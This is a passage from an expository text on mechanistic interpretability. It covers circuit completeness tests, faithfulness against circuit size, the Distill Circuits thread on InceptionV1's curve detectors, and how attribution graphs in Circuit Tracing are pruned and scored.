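
The arrows in the six-node network couldn't show whether Y needed both inputs or only one. In trained networks, each input can also contribute its own share. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three cases AND, OR and ADDER gates, and distinguish them using two kinds of intervention.

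Noising starts from a run on the normal sentence and replaces one connection's activity with activity from an altered sentence. Denoising does the reverse: it starts from the altered sentence and restores one connection's normal activity. Each gate responds differently:

| Gate | Remove one input (noising) | Restore one input (denoising) |
|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both inputs | Output changes | No effect |
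| OR: either input is enough | No effect | Output changes |
| ADDER: inputs add up | Output changes partly | Output changes partly |

Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit twice, once with each intervention. An edge that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate, an edge that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and an edge in both belongs to an ADDER. The two circuits need to be about the same size, because a much larger one includes ADDER edges that the other lacks, and the comparison mislabels them.

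To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component in GPT-2 small, again for indirect object identification. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one at AND gates, but much more at ADDER gates. At OR gates, removing one edge did little damage.

The labels were also consistent with the known head classes. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, which is consistent with some heads acting as backups for others, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. Real activity is not simply on or off, so a label like AND is an approximation, but it is more informative than two unlabeled arrows.

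Most automated methods use noising alone, so they can miss one of two inputs when either is enough. A search that removes edges one by one can delete the first without any loss and then has to keep the second. Which one it keeps depends on the search order or the random starting values, so two runs can produce different diagrams of the same mechanism. Combining both interventions made the circuits more consistent between runs. It also made them more complete, in the slightly different sense that removing the whole circuit from the model reduced task performance more.

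But the combined circuits were only about as faithful as the ones from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their circuits' advantage hard to show.

### Match as a function of size

A single score also doesn't show how much the match would change if the circuit were slightly larger or smaller. Readers need a curve of match against circuit size to see this, and the curve's shape depends on how "match" is defined.

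In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) pruned components of GPT-2 small, down to individual neurons, and compared the result with two methods that prune edges. The table gives their results for indirect object identification. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next words are from the model's, and 0 means they are identical.

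| Circuit | Attention heads | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 144 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Node pruning (Haider and colleagues) | 21 | 3.20 | 0.6 |
| Edge pruning | 41 | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 116 | −0.18 | 2.45 |

The 21-head circuit does as well as the 41-head circuit on logit difference, but the 41-head circuit is noticeably closer to the model on KL divergence. The circuit with the most heads is by far the worst, even though all three methods removed about 96% or 97% of the edges, so readers can't tell much about a circuit's quality from its size alone.

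These numbers also don't show that the 21-head circuit, strangely, has no heads in the layers where Wang and colleagues found the previous token, induction and S-inhibition heads. The choice of replacement activity may explain this. Haider and colleagues took it from altered sentences that are also examples of the task, but with a different answer. If these sentences repeat a name in the same position, the replacement activity already contains the position signal, and the heads that normally produce it look unnecessary. The smaller number of heads is also somewhat misleading, because the circuit keeps all 12 MLP layers and about two thirds of their hidden neurons. The circuit has no arrows, since the method doesn't identify which remaining parts communicate.

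Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, plotted full curves of match against circuit size for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For thousands of ordinary sentences, they started at the output and repeatedly added the connection that made the largest relative contribution to its target. They measured the match at 26 sizes using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the circuit and the model assign to each word.

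The error fell steeply at first. About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the model's most likely next word, and about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability. Reducing the error much further took roughly ten times as many connections. Sentences tended to need more connections when their continuation was uncertain or when the model predicted a rare word.

Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1% of a model's connections as a rule of thumb for the smallest circuit worth considering. They count each pair of token positions separately, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about five million connections on a text of 100 tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 5,000, which is still a lot for a figure. A better search might find smaller circuits. Theirs ranks connections by the size of their contribution, which is easy to calculate but doesn't guarantee that a connection matters,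 and it replaces everything else with zeros.

#### A version with guarantees

All these scores depend on what the researchers put in place of the missing parts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) avoid this choice by assuming that every part of the model their explanation doesn't cover takes whatever values would hurt accuracy most. They then use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher bound, or both.

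"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The length of a proof is roughly the number of calculations needed to check it.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
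|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Splitting the model into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The models' actual accuracy stays the same. The guarantee falls because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, so the proof has to allow for their worst possible effect. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for models that the simplified explanation fitted better.

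Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But it is far from usable for a circuit like the one in GPT-2 small. The tiny models have only one layer and no MLPs, yet small worst-case errors multiplied so quickly that some proofs guaranteed almost nothing. In a larger model, these errors would grow across many more layers.

### What to put in the caption

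Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their knockout procedure precisely and to report the worst case as well as the average. For a published diagram, that means naming the model, sentences, units and replacement activity next to the score, and stating whether the test covered the arrows or only the boxes. The caption should also give the spread between prompts, the worst incompleteness score, how hard the researchers searched for it, and any results on other kinds of sentences. If there is room, a small plot of the match at several circuit sizes is more useful than one percentage.

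Most of these figures already exist for the indirect object identification circuit. A caption that used them could read:

> This diagram shows a circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small, on sentences from 15 templates. It includes 26 of the 144 attention heads, and all MLP layers stay active. With the other heads fixed at their average over three-name sentences, the mean logit difference is 3.10, against 3.56 for the full model (87%), but individual sentences vary widely. This test covers only the heads; removing all connections not shown gives nearly 150%. When the same heads are removed from the circuit and the model, the largest mismatch found in ten runs of a greedy search is 3.09. The smallest contribution of any head is 0.04. The circuit was not tested on other sentence types.

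## Publishing a circuit as an interactive article: the Distill format

A diagram and its caption show only the parts of a circuit that the authors picked. Distill, an online machine-learning journal that paused in 2021, published articles as web pages with clickable figures, which also let readers look at parts of the network that the authors never discussed. Its Circuits thread, a series of articles, used this format for InceptionV1, the image classifier in *Zoom In*.

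### The Circuits thread

The thread ran from March 2020 to 2021 and published nine articles. Its organisers thought the natural unit of publication was a short paper on one circuit or one small family of features, an unusually narrow topic for machine learning. They planned to publish critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields alongside these papers and to discuss the work in an open chat channel. They also warned readers to treat everything in the thread as early-stage research. The list of contents has no separate commentaries, so readers see little of the planned outside criticism.

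The articles depend on one another. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) established what ten neurons respond to. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explained how the network computes those responses, and *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) described the drawing methods used throughout the thread. This division keeps each article focused, but readers of *Curve Circuits* alone must take it on trust that the ten neurons detect curves.

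InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. Most of the thread's detailed examples come from these layers, where the method works best.

### Pictures for neurons and grids for connections

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron at every position in the image, and one curve-detecting neuron can find curves anywhere. Researchers refer to neurons by codes such as 4b:409 (neuron 409 in layer mixed4b). These codes are uninformative and hard to remember, so the thread usually represents a neuron with a picture instead.

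This picture, called a feature visualization, comes from a program that adjusts an image step by step until it excites the neuron as strongly as possible. For 4b:409, the image has a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly like a dog's head. Photographs that excite this neuron also show dogs, but Olah points out that they don't reveal whether the neuron responds to the whole head, to snouts or to a kind of fur found only on heads. The generated image helps to settle this because the program shapes everything in it to excite the neuron.

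A feature visualization shows what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron could respond to something quite different when it fires weakly. *Curve Detectors* therefore also samples ordinary photographs at every level of the neuron's activity. Voss and colleagues compare feature visualizations to variable names in a computer program, which help readers keep track of a value without fully describing it.

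The connection between two neurons appears as a small coloured grid, often five cells by five. Each cell represents a position relative to the later neuron. When the earlier neuron fires at that position, it excites the later one if the cell's weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. When an early curve detector feeds a later one with the same orientation, the positive cells form a curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or near zero. The later neuron therefore fires most strongly when short curves line up along a longer arc.

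A grid shows the sign, size and position of an influence, so it contains more information than an arrow in the indirect object identification figure. But it doesn't always show the network's weights directly. Many of InceptionV1's layers first reduce their inputs to a small number of channels and then apply a five-by-five convolution. To make a grid for these layers, the thread multiplies the two sets of weights and ignores the ReLU between them, an operation that replaces negative values with zero.

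Neurons in one layer that respond to small variations of the same thing form a family, such as curve detectors with different orientations. In the thread, the researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, but they called this sorting ad hoc and suspected that some families were real and others merely convenient.

### A car detector made from wheels and windows

One of the simplest circuits in *Zoom In* ends in a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars. Olah and colleagues explain this neuron using features from the previous layer. It responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom.

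An invented three-by-three version shows how to read the grids. All three cells in a row have the same weight:

| Row | Weight from the window neuron | Weight from the wheel neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +1 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 |

Suppose an image has one window in the top row and two wheels in the bottom row, and each makes its neuron fire with a value of 1. The car neuron receives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the image is turned upside down, the neuron receives −3, which ReLU turns into 0.

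But three wheels in the bottom row and no windows also add up to 3. The grids show that the neuron adds up its inputs, which the arrows in a schematic don't specify. The grids don't show the neuron's threshold, which determines whether a car must have both windows and wheels to activate it.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, particularly dogs, instead of building another pure car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. But superposition is a serious problem for the thread's visual vocabulary, because a feature visualization of one of these neurons might show mostly dog, and a reader who treated the image as the neuron's name would miss the car.

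### Showing many connections at once

A neuron in layer mixed3b, where the curve detectors are, can receive input from 256 neurons in the previous layer, which would take 256 grids to draw. Important influences may also come from several layers back. Voss and colleagues describe five ways to make such a figure manageable, and each of them discards something:

| Method | What the figure shows | What it discards |
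|---|---|---|
| Largest weights | One grid for each of the strongest inputs | A long tail of small weights |
| Three-colour summary | All inputs reduced to red, green and blue | What each input responds to |
| One image per position | What excites the neuron at each place | Separate causes at the same place |
| Weight factors | A few combinations of inputs | The role of each individual neuron |
| Expanded weights | The net effect of neurons several layers back | Effects that depend on ReLU |

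The thread mostly uses the largest weights. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights contribute, and that neurons that respond to several unrelated things suggest it could be a lot.

The three-colour summary uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few components that contain no negative values. It is a quick way to look for spatial patterns. For instance, it showed that the weights in the last layers of certain vision models form horizontal bands.

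Drawing one image per position produces an especially readable picture of the car neuron, with windows above wheels. This works because mostly one kind of thing activates the neuron at each position. If a neuron responds to two very different things at the same position, a single image can't show both.

Weight factors can summarise several neurons together. InceptionV1 has a family of high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Two factors account for much of the wiring of six of these detectors. One factor combines neurons that respond to fine detail, and the other combines neurons that respond to smooth areas. The six detectors differ mainly in how they arrange the two factors. But a factor is a mixture, so it can have several meanings. If every neuron in a paper has its own factors, the separate figures are also hard to connect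 into an account of the whole network.

#### When an influence cancels out on paper

Multiplying the weights of successive layers gives expanded weights, which can reveal a simple pattern behind a complicated one. For example, neuron 208 in mixed3b combines many detectors that compare black and white with colour. Expanding the weights back one more layer shows that, together, these detectors respond when there is no colour in the centre.

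The same multiplication can also hide a cause completely. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that fire when fine detail meets a smooth area, whichever side the detail is on. In a simplified example with invented weights, an early neuron, H, responds to fine detail on the left. It excites detector A (detail on the left) with a weight of 1 and inhibits detector B (detail on the right) with a weight of −1. The boundary detector adds A and B, so the multiplied weights from H sum to zero.

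Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gives (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0, so H appears to have no effect. But when the network runs and H fires with a value of 1, A also becomes 1. B would become −1, but ReLU sets it to 0. The boundary detector therefore receives 1, all of it from H.

Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a boundary detector, neuron 345 in mixed3b. They suggest measuring one neuron's influence on another for a particular image instead, or looking for the strongest influence it can have.

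### The curve circuit and its hand-built copy

*Curve Circuits* applies this vocabulary to a family of ten neurons in mixed3b. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in its preferred orientation. The circuit that computes their responses has about 50,000 parameters.

#### Evidence that the neurons detect curves

*Curve Detectors* presents extensive behavioural evidence. Drawings of simple curves raised a neuron's activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. Rotating a photograph made one curve detector stop firing as the next began. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly they excited neuron 379, and found that its strongest activity reliably occurred on images with curves.

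Strong activity is rare, however. Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activity by its contribution to the neuron's average output and found that clear and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, which is plausible because pictures of what had excited the neuron revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But with a figure this low, a sceptic could still suspect a second function. *Zoom In* acknowledges that its evidence can't fully exclude rare secondary cases.

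#### How families compress the explanation

The mechanism has three main stages:

1. Gabor filters, which respond to short edges at one orientation, combine into simple line detectors.
2. These combine into better line detectors and small curve detectors.
3. Lines and small curves combine into the ten full curve detectors.

At each stage, the weights are positive where the smaller shape runs along the larger one. This short description can cover 50,000 parameters because most of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, and their weights rotate with them. The thread calls this symmetry "equivariance".

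*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) illustrates equivariance with four early and four later curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. Drawing every connection between them takes 16 grids. If the symmetry were perfect, four grids would be enough (same orientation, opposite orientation, and a quarter turn in each direction), because the other 12 would be rotated copies. The article simplifies further by concentrating on two relationships: an early detector excites the later one with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation.

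Symmetry reduces what a reader has to understand in the whole curve circuit by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters. The reduction is this large because it treats every member of a family as a copy of one example, but the real copies are imperfect. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* uses four detectors chosen to make the circuit "as simple and pedagogical as possible", with clean weights and even spacing. The full family of ten leaves two large gaps in the range of orientations. *Curve Detectors* also found that barely visible changes to a curve can shift a neuron's activity by several standard deviations, which the three-stage account doesn't explain.

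#### Building the circuit from scratch

*Curve Circuits* tests its account with a second network that was never trained. Olah set the weights by hand, without looking at those in InceptionV1, and Cammarata expanded the result for the article. Olah described the original version as a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers.

They then showed artificial curves to both networks. The hand-built neurons approximated the responses of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. But they were less robust, responding poorly when colour or texture varied, which natural curve detectors largely ignore.

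This test has an advantage over the knockout tests of the indirect object identification circuit. Those tests kept all of GPT-2 small's MLP layers running, so the circuit could rely on computation that its diagram doesn't show. A network built from scratch contains only the algorithm written down for it, so if it detects curves, that algorithm is enough to detect curves.

The test is weaker evidence about whether InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because two different mechanisms can produce similar responses. The weight grids are separate evidence, because they show the proposed pattern in the original network. The copy's trouble with colour and texture suggests where the explanation is incomplete. Some of the 50,000 parameters presumably make the natural detectors robust, and the three-stage account leaves them out.

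Another way to test a circuit is to edit the original network and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Olah reported that removing the dog-head circuit's detector for right-facing heads and necks caused InceptionV1 to misclassify animals that faced right.

### What readers can explore and what authors still choose

The thread's catalogue of early neurons lets readers click on any neuron and see the 50 neurons in the previous layer with the strongest connections to it, and the 50 in the next layer that it affects most. This feature is meant for anyone who worries that the published examples were cherry-picked. Someone who doubts the equivariance article's claim about rotation can, for example, open a curve detector that the article left out and check whether its weights follow the same pattern, which a static figure wouldn't allow.

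Some Distill articles also linked to notebooks, web pages where readers could rerun or change the code behind a figure. Distill (2018) reported that more than 6,000 readers had opened them, about 3% of those who viewed those articles. A few careful readers may be enough to find a mistake, but for the other 97%, the published figures matter much more than the notebooks.

Even readers who click on everything are limited by the authors' choices. The most important was to make neurons the clickable units. The authors also decided how to rank connections, where one family ends and another begins, and what to call each family. For a neuron in mixed3b, the catalogue shows 50 of the 256 possible inputs.

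Later research showed that much depended on that last decision. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layers. These small networks re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Gorton found curve features at several orientations where the thread had found no neuron. Neuron 359, which the thread had labelled a "double curve" detector, mostly split into two single-curve features and a weaker double-curve one. The double-curve feature shrank when Gorton trained the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time, so it may be an artefact of the method. Gorton presents the work as a very early report based on examples.

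Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) revised this account again in *Structuring Sparsity*. Their method looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones. They found that the curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous curve manifold, a smooth, low-dimensional region of the network's activity. On this view, the ten neurons sample a continuous range of curves, and the gaps between them are due to the sampling. Readers who clicked through the catalogue were unlikely to discover this because they saw one neuron at a time.

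### Evidence that interaction helps

Hohman, Conlen and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, examined more than sixty interactive articles and identified five things the format can do: connect people with data, make systems playful, prompt readers to reflect, personalise reading, and reduce cognitive load. Much of their evidence comes from research on education and visualization. For example, students learn more when they explain material to themselves, and people do better when information is presented in segments than all at once. A circuit article can apply the first finding by asking readers to predict a neuron's response before showing it, and the second by hiding weaker connections until readers click to reveal them.

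Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested whether interactive articles themselves improve communication and learning. Large publishers are unwilling to share their data, and laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary reading. In one of the few available data points, the New York Times said that only a fraction of its readers interacted with such content and suggested that designers should move away from it. Conlen's *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* also describes a lack of evidence about how people use these articles in real situations.

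Hohman told Storybench, a site about digital journalism, that interactive techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". Readers of a circuit article also need to judge whether the explanation is correct and predict what the network will do on a new image, and better retention would not by itself show that they can do either.

Hohman and colleagues warn that changes in web technology can also break interactive articles within a few years. If a weight grid appears only after a click, readers lose that evidence when the interaction stops working. Authors can reduce this risk by putting the essential grids in the static page and archiving the data behind the rest. Hohman and colleagues also note that making interactive articles accessible to people with disabilities remains an unsolved problem.

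### Why Distill paused

In July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely (Distill, 2021). The editors were volunteers, and they attributed their burnout partly to conflicting goals. They wanted to mentor authors but also had to decide whether to reject their papers. They also wanted to publish their own articles, but critics saw this as a sign that the journal existed to promote its editors.

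The workload was also unsustainable. Editors often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission, which they compared to writing a short article themselves. Distill had already reported in 2018, after publishing only 12 papers, that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and had changed its review process in response.

By 2021, Distill's editors had also stopped believing that researchers would produce more interactive work if a proper journal published it, which was why they had founded Distill. They now thought that open-minded institutions would value good articles wherever they appeared, and that a journal would not persuade conservative ones. They thought the main obstacle was "the amount of effort it takes to produce these articles", together with the rare combination of scientific and design skills required.

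The contributor notes in *Curve Circuits* show some of this effort. Olah prototyped many of the weight diagrams and Cammarata extended them. Shan Carter helped design the interfaces, Ludwig Schubert was responsible for the computing infrastructure behind many experiments, and Chelsea Voss helped substantially with editing. Cammarata also built software to extract the figures so that readers could reproduce them in notebooks. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) writes that each Distill article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and that the journal has no successor.

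The format has survived through self-publication, which Distill's editors expected to become the norm for such articles. They left their web template free for anyone to use. In their view, authors who publish their own work can move faster, experiment more with the format and get more useful comments from colleagues than from overworked reviewers. The editors accepted that peer review can filter out weak papers and protect against errors, but doubted that journals were the most effective way to provide it.

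The best-known continuation of this format for circuits is the Transformer Circuits Thread, which researchers at Anthropic publish on their own website. *Circuit Tracing*, which appeared there in 2025, has an interactive interface for its attribution graphs, and Olah and Carter are among its authors. Other groups also publish this way. The interpretability company Goodfire published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* on its own site and reported that its best replacement model gave results consistent with the original paper's.

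Self-publication spares volunteer editors work, but authors still have to design and program the figures, which favours teams that can pay for specialists. Self-publication also makes outside checks depend on whether another group decides to repeat the research, as Goodfire did.

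## Pruning and laying out an attribution graph

The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* are interactive, like the figures in Distill, but readers see only a small part of each one. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues score the nodes by their influence on the output, delete most of them, and arrange the rest on the page. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

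### From the model to a graph

The replacement model keeps the original's attention heads but swaps its MLP layers for a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of every MLP layer using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. An average of 235 are active on each token, and the normalised reconstruction error is about 22%.

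Without correction, this replacement model's errors would build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes, which restore the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values in the original model. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt.

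This exact match would hold even for a transcoder that had learned nothing, because the error nodes would supply the entire output of the MLP layers. A better test of the features is how much the graph relies on the error nodes.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

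edge weight = a_s × w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the source's activation on this prompt, and w_{s→t} is its effect on the target per unit of activation. The weight includes every path through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature. Tokens and error nodes have no separate activation, so their vectors go directly into the weight.

With attention and scaling fixed, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, before the threshold that determines whether it activates. The edges therefore have a size, a sign and a rule for combining them, all of which the arrows in the indirect object identification figure lack. Because attention is fixed, the graph can't explain why heads attend to particular positions.

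### Ranking nodes by their influence

A feature can matter a lot without having a strong direct edge to the output, so the ranking has to take indirect paths into account. Ameisen and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. Each node's inputs now sum to 1. The matrix A contains these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
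2. Multiply the shares along each path to get its strength, and add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. Since A covers paths of one step, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on, the total is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Read off each node's influence from the output's row of B. If there are several possible next tokens, average their rows, weighted by probability.
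4. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones as long as they account for no more than 80% of the total.
5. Repeat the calculation for the remaining nodes. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's own influence, and keep the top edges that make up 98% of the total score.

A made-up graph with four nodes is small enough to prune by hand. Its nodes are a token T, a feature F, an error node E and an output Y.

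| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| T → F | 3 | 0.75 |
| E → F | −1 | 0.25 |
| F → Y | 6 | 0.6 |
| E → Y | 3 | 0.3 |
| T → Y | 1 | 0.1 |

F receives 3 − 1 = 2. If its activation is also 2 and each unit adds 3 to Y, the edge from F to Y has a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. No path has more than two steps, so A³ and all higher powers are zero. The influence of each node on Y is:

- F: 0.6
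- T: 0.1 directly, plus 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 through F, which makes 0.55
- E: 0.3 directly, plus 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 through F, which makes 0.45

The total is 1.6. F and T together account for 72% of it, and including E would exceed the 80% limit, so E is excluded.

With E gone, all of F's input comes from T, and Y gets 6/7 of its input from F and 1/7 from T. The edges T → F and F → Y each score 0.86, and T → Y scores 0.14. The two strongest edges make up 92% of the total score, so a threshold of 98% keeps all three. A threshold of 90% would delete T → Y and leave a single chain from T through F to Y.

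The pruned drawing looks like a full explanation, although 45% of the influence on Y came from the error node that pruning removed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models, avoids this by keeping every error node.

Step 1 ignores signs, so the inhibitory edge from E to F counts the same as an excitatory one. This avoids the cancellation that hid a cause in Distill's expanded weights, but you can't tell from a node's high rank whether it supports the output or works against it. Cancellation can still happen within a single edge, because the edge's weight is a sum over several routes.

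Influence is a property of the replacement model, but it seems to be a reasonable guide to the original. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model on 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect on the output better than direct edge weights or activations did.

### Two scores for what the graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. For the graph completeness score, they calculate the share of each node's immediate inputs that comes from features and tokens, then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

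In the four-node example, before pruning, features and tokens supply 0.75 of F's input and 0.7 of Y's. With weights of 0.6 for F and 1 for the output Y, the completeness score is (0.6 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.7) / 1.6 = 0.72. The replacement score is the token's total influence, 0.55.

Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit". The gap between the scores can be large, as on a prompt that the model completes with "telephone":

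| Replacement model | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

A per-layer transcoder is a simpler design in which each feature writes only to its own layer. Graphs from the two designs are almost equally complete, but far less of the per-layer graph can be traced back to the prompt. Longer paths are a likely reason, because some influence is lost to error nodes at every step. A two-step path retains 64% of the influence if features and tokens explain 80% of the input at each step, while a four-step path retains only 37% if they explain 78%.

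Neither score measures how readable a graph is. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built attribution graphs from ordinary MLP neurons. Including every neuron gives a perfect replacement score of 1.0, because error nodes have nothing left to supply, but the graph would be no easier to understand than the model. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the number of active units constant. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) did so when it compared two ways of dividing a total of 360 active features per token among a transcoder's layers. Averaged over 100 prompts, the replacement score was 0.62 when the number of features in each layer could vary and 0.58 when it was fixed. The completeness scores were nearly the same (0.90 and 0.89).

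Scores from different papers are harder to compare. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness in *CLT-Forge*, but they studied GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with their own transcoders.

The same two names can also refer to a different measurement. According to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the website Neuronpedia calculates both scores for the part of a graph a user has selected, and only features the user has grouped count as explained. A paper that reports either score should therefore state whether it applies to the full graph, the pruned graph or a hand-picked part.

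### Where pruning gets expensive

To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count deleted nodes as errors. They published four versions of the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the completeness lost per 100 nodes removed since the row above.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Graph completeness | Loss per 100 nodes |
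|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Removing the first 99 nodes causes little loss. Below 137 nodes, each removal causes about four times as much loss as before, and below 55 nodes the loss per node nearly triples again. The default is therefore already on the steep part of the curve, at least for this prompt. In the 55-node graph, 30% of the input to influential nodes comes from error nodes or from nodes that pruning removed.

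Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary; they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graph small enough to read. Later papers have adopted their 80% threshold for nodes, including *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which keeps 95% of the edge influence instead of 98%. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use the original 80% and 98% in the sample code for *circuit-tracer*, but the links to their two example graphs set the pruning threshold to 0.6 and 0.7. Two graphs can therefore differ in size only because they were pruned at different thresholds, and readers can't tell whether this is the reason if the captions omit the thresholds.

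A graph may also be incomplete before it is pruned. Calculating every edge for a long prompt takes a lot of compute, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and explore only the most influential nodes, counting the unexplored ones as errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced the inputs of at most 7,500 features per graph, partly because larger graphs didn't fit well in memory.

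Researchers can also make a graph smaller by training the transcoder to use fewer features. In a joint post by five organisations in August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used GPT-2 to compare this method with pruning. For a given final size, combining the two produced the best graphs. They recommend training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

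### Compression before anything is drawn

Using a cross-layer transcoder instead of per-layer transcoders also shortens the explanation. For an analogy about capital cities, it reduced the average path from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths have fewer features to interpret and are less likely to be broken by a missing feature.

The difference arises because models often repeat a signal. In many models, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so earlier information fades unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in layer 1 that write to many later layers.

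In the per-layer graph, some of the seven Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The shorter cross-layer graph would lose little if the seven features only passed on the same signal, but it can't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism.

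Completeness and replacement scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because they measure how much influence passes through features. A feature that skips five layers counts as fully explained even if the model did something interesting in those layers. Researchers can look for skipped steps by comparing the graph with a per-layer version for the same prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues did here.

Transcoders can also break up a pattern that spans many inputs. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, each responding to certain combinations of inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to transcoders being trained to preserve information but not its geometry. A reader could conclude from such a graph that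 the model memorised a table, even though the transcoder may have introduced it.

### Where the nodes go on the page

The two March 2025 papers come from largely the same team and use the same pruning method, but they arrange their graphs differently.

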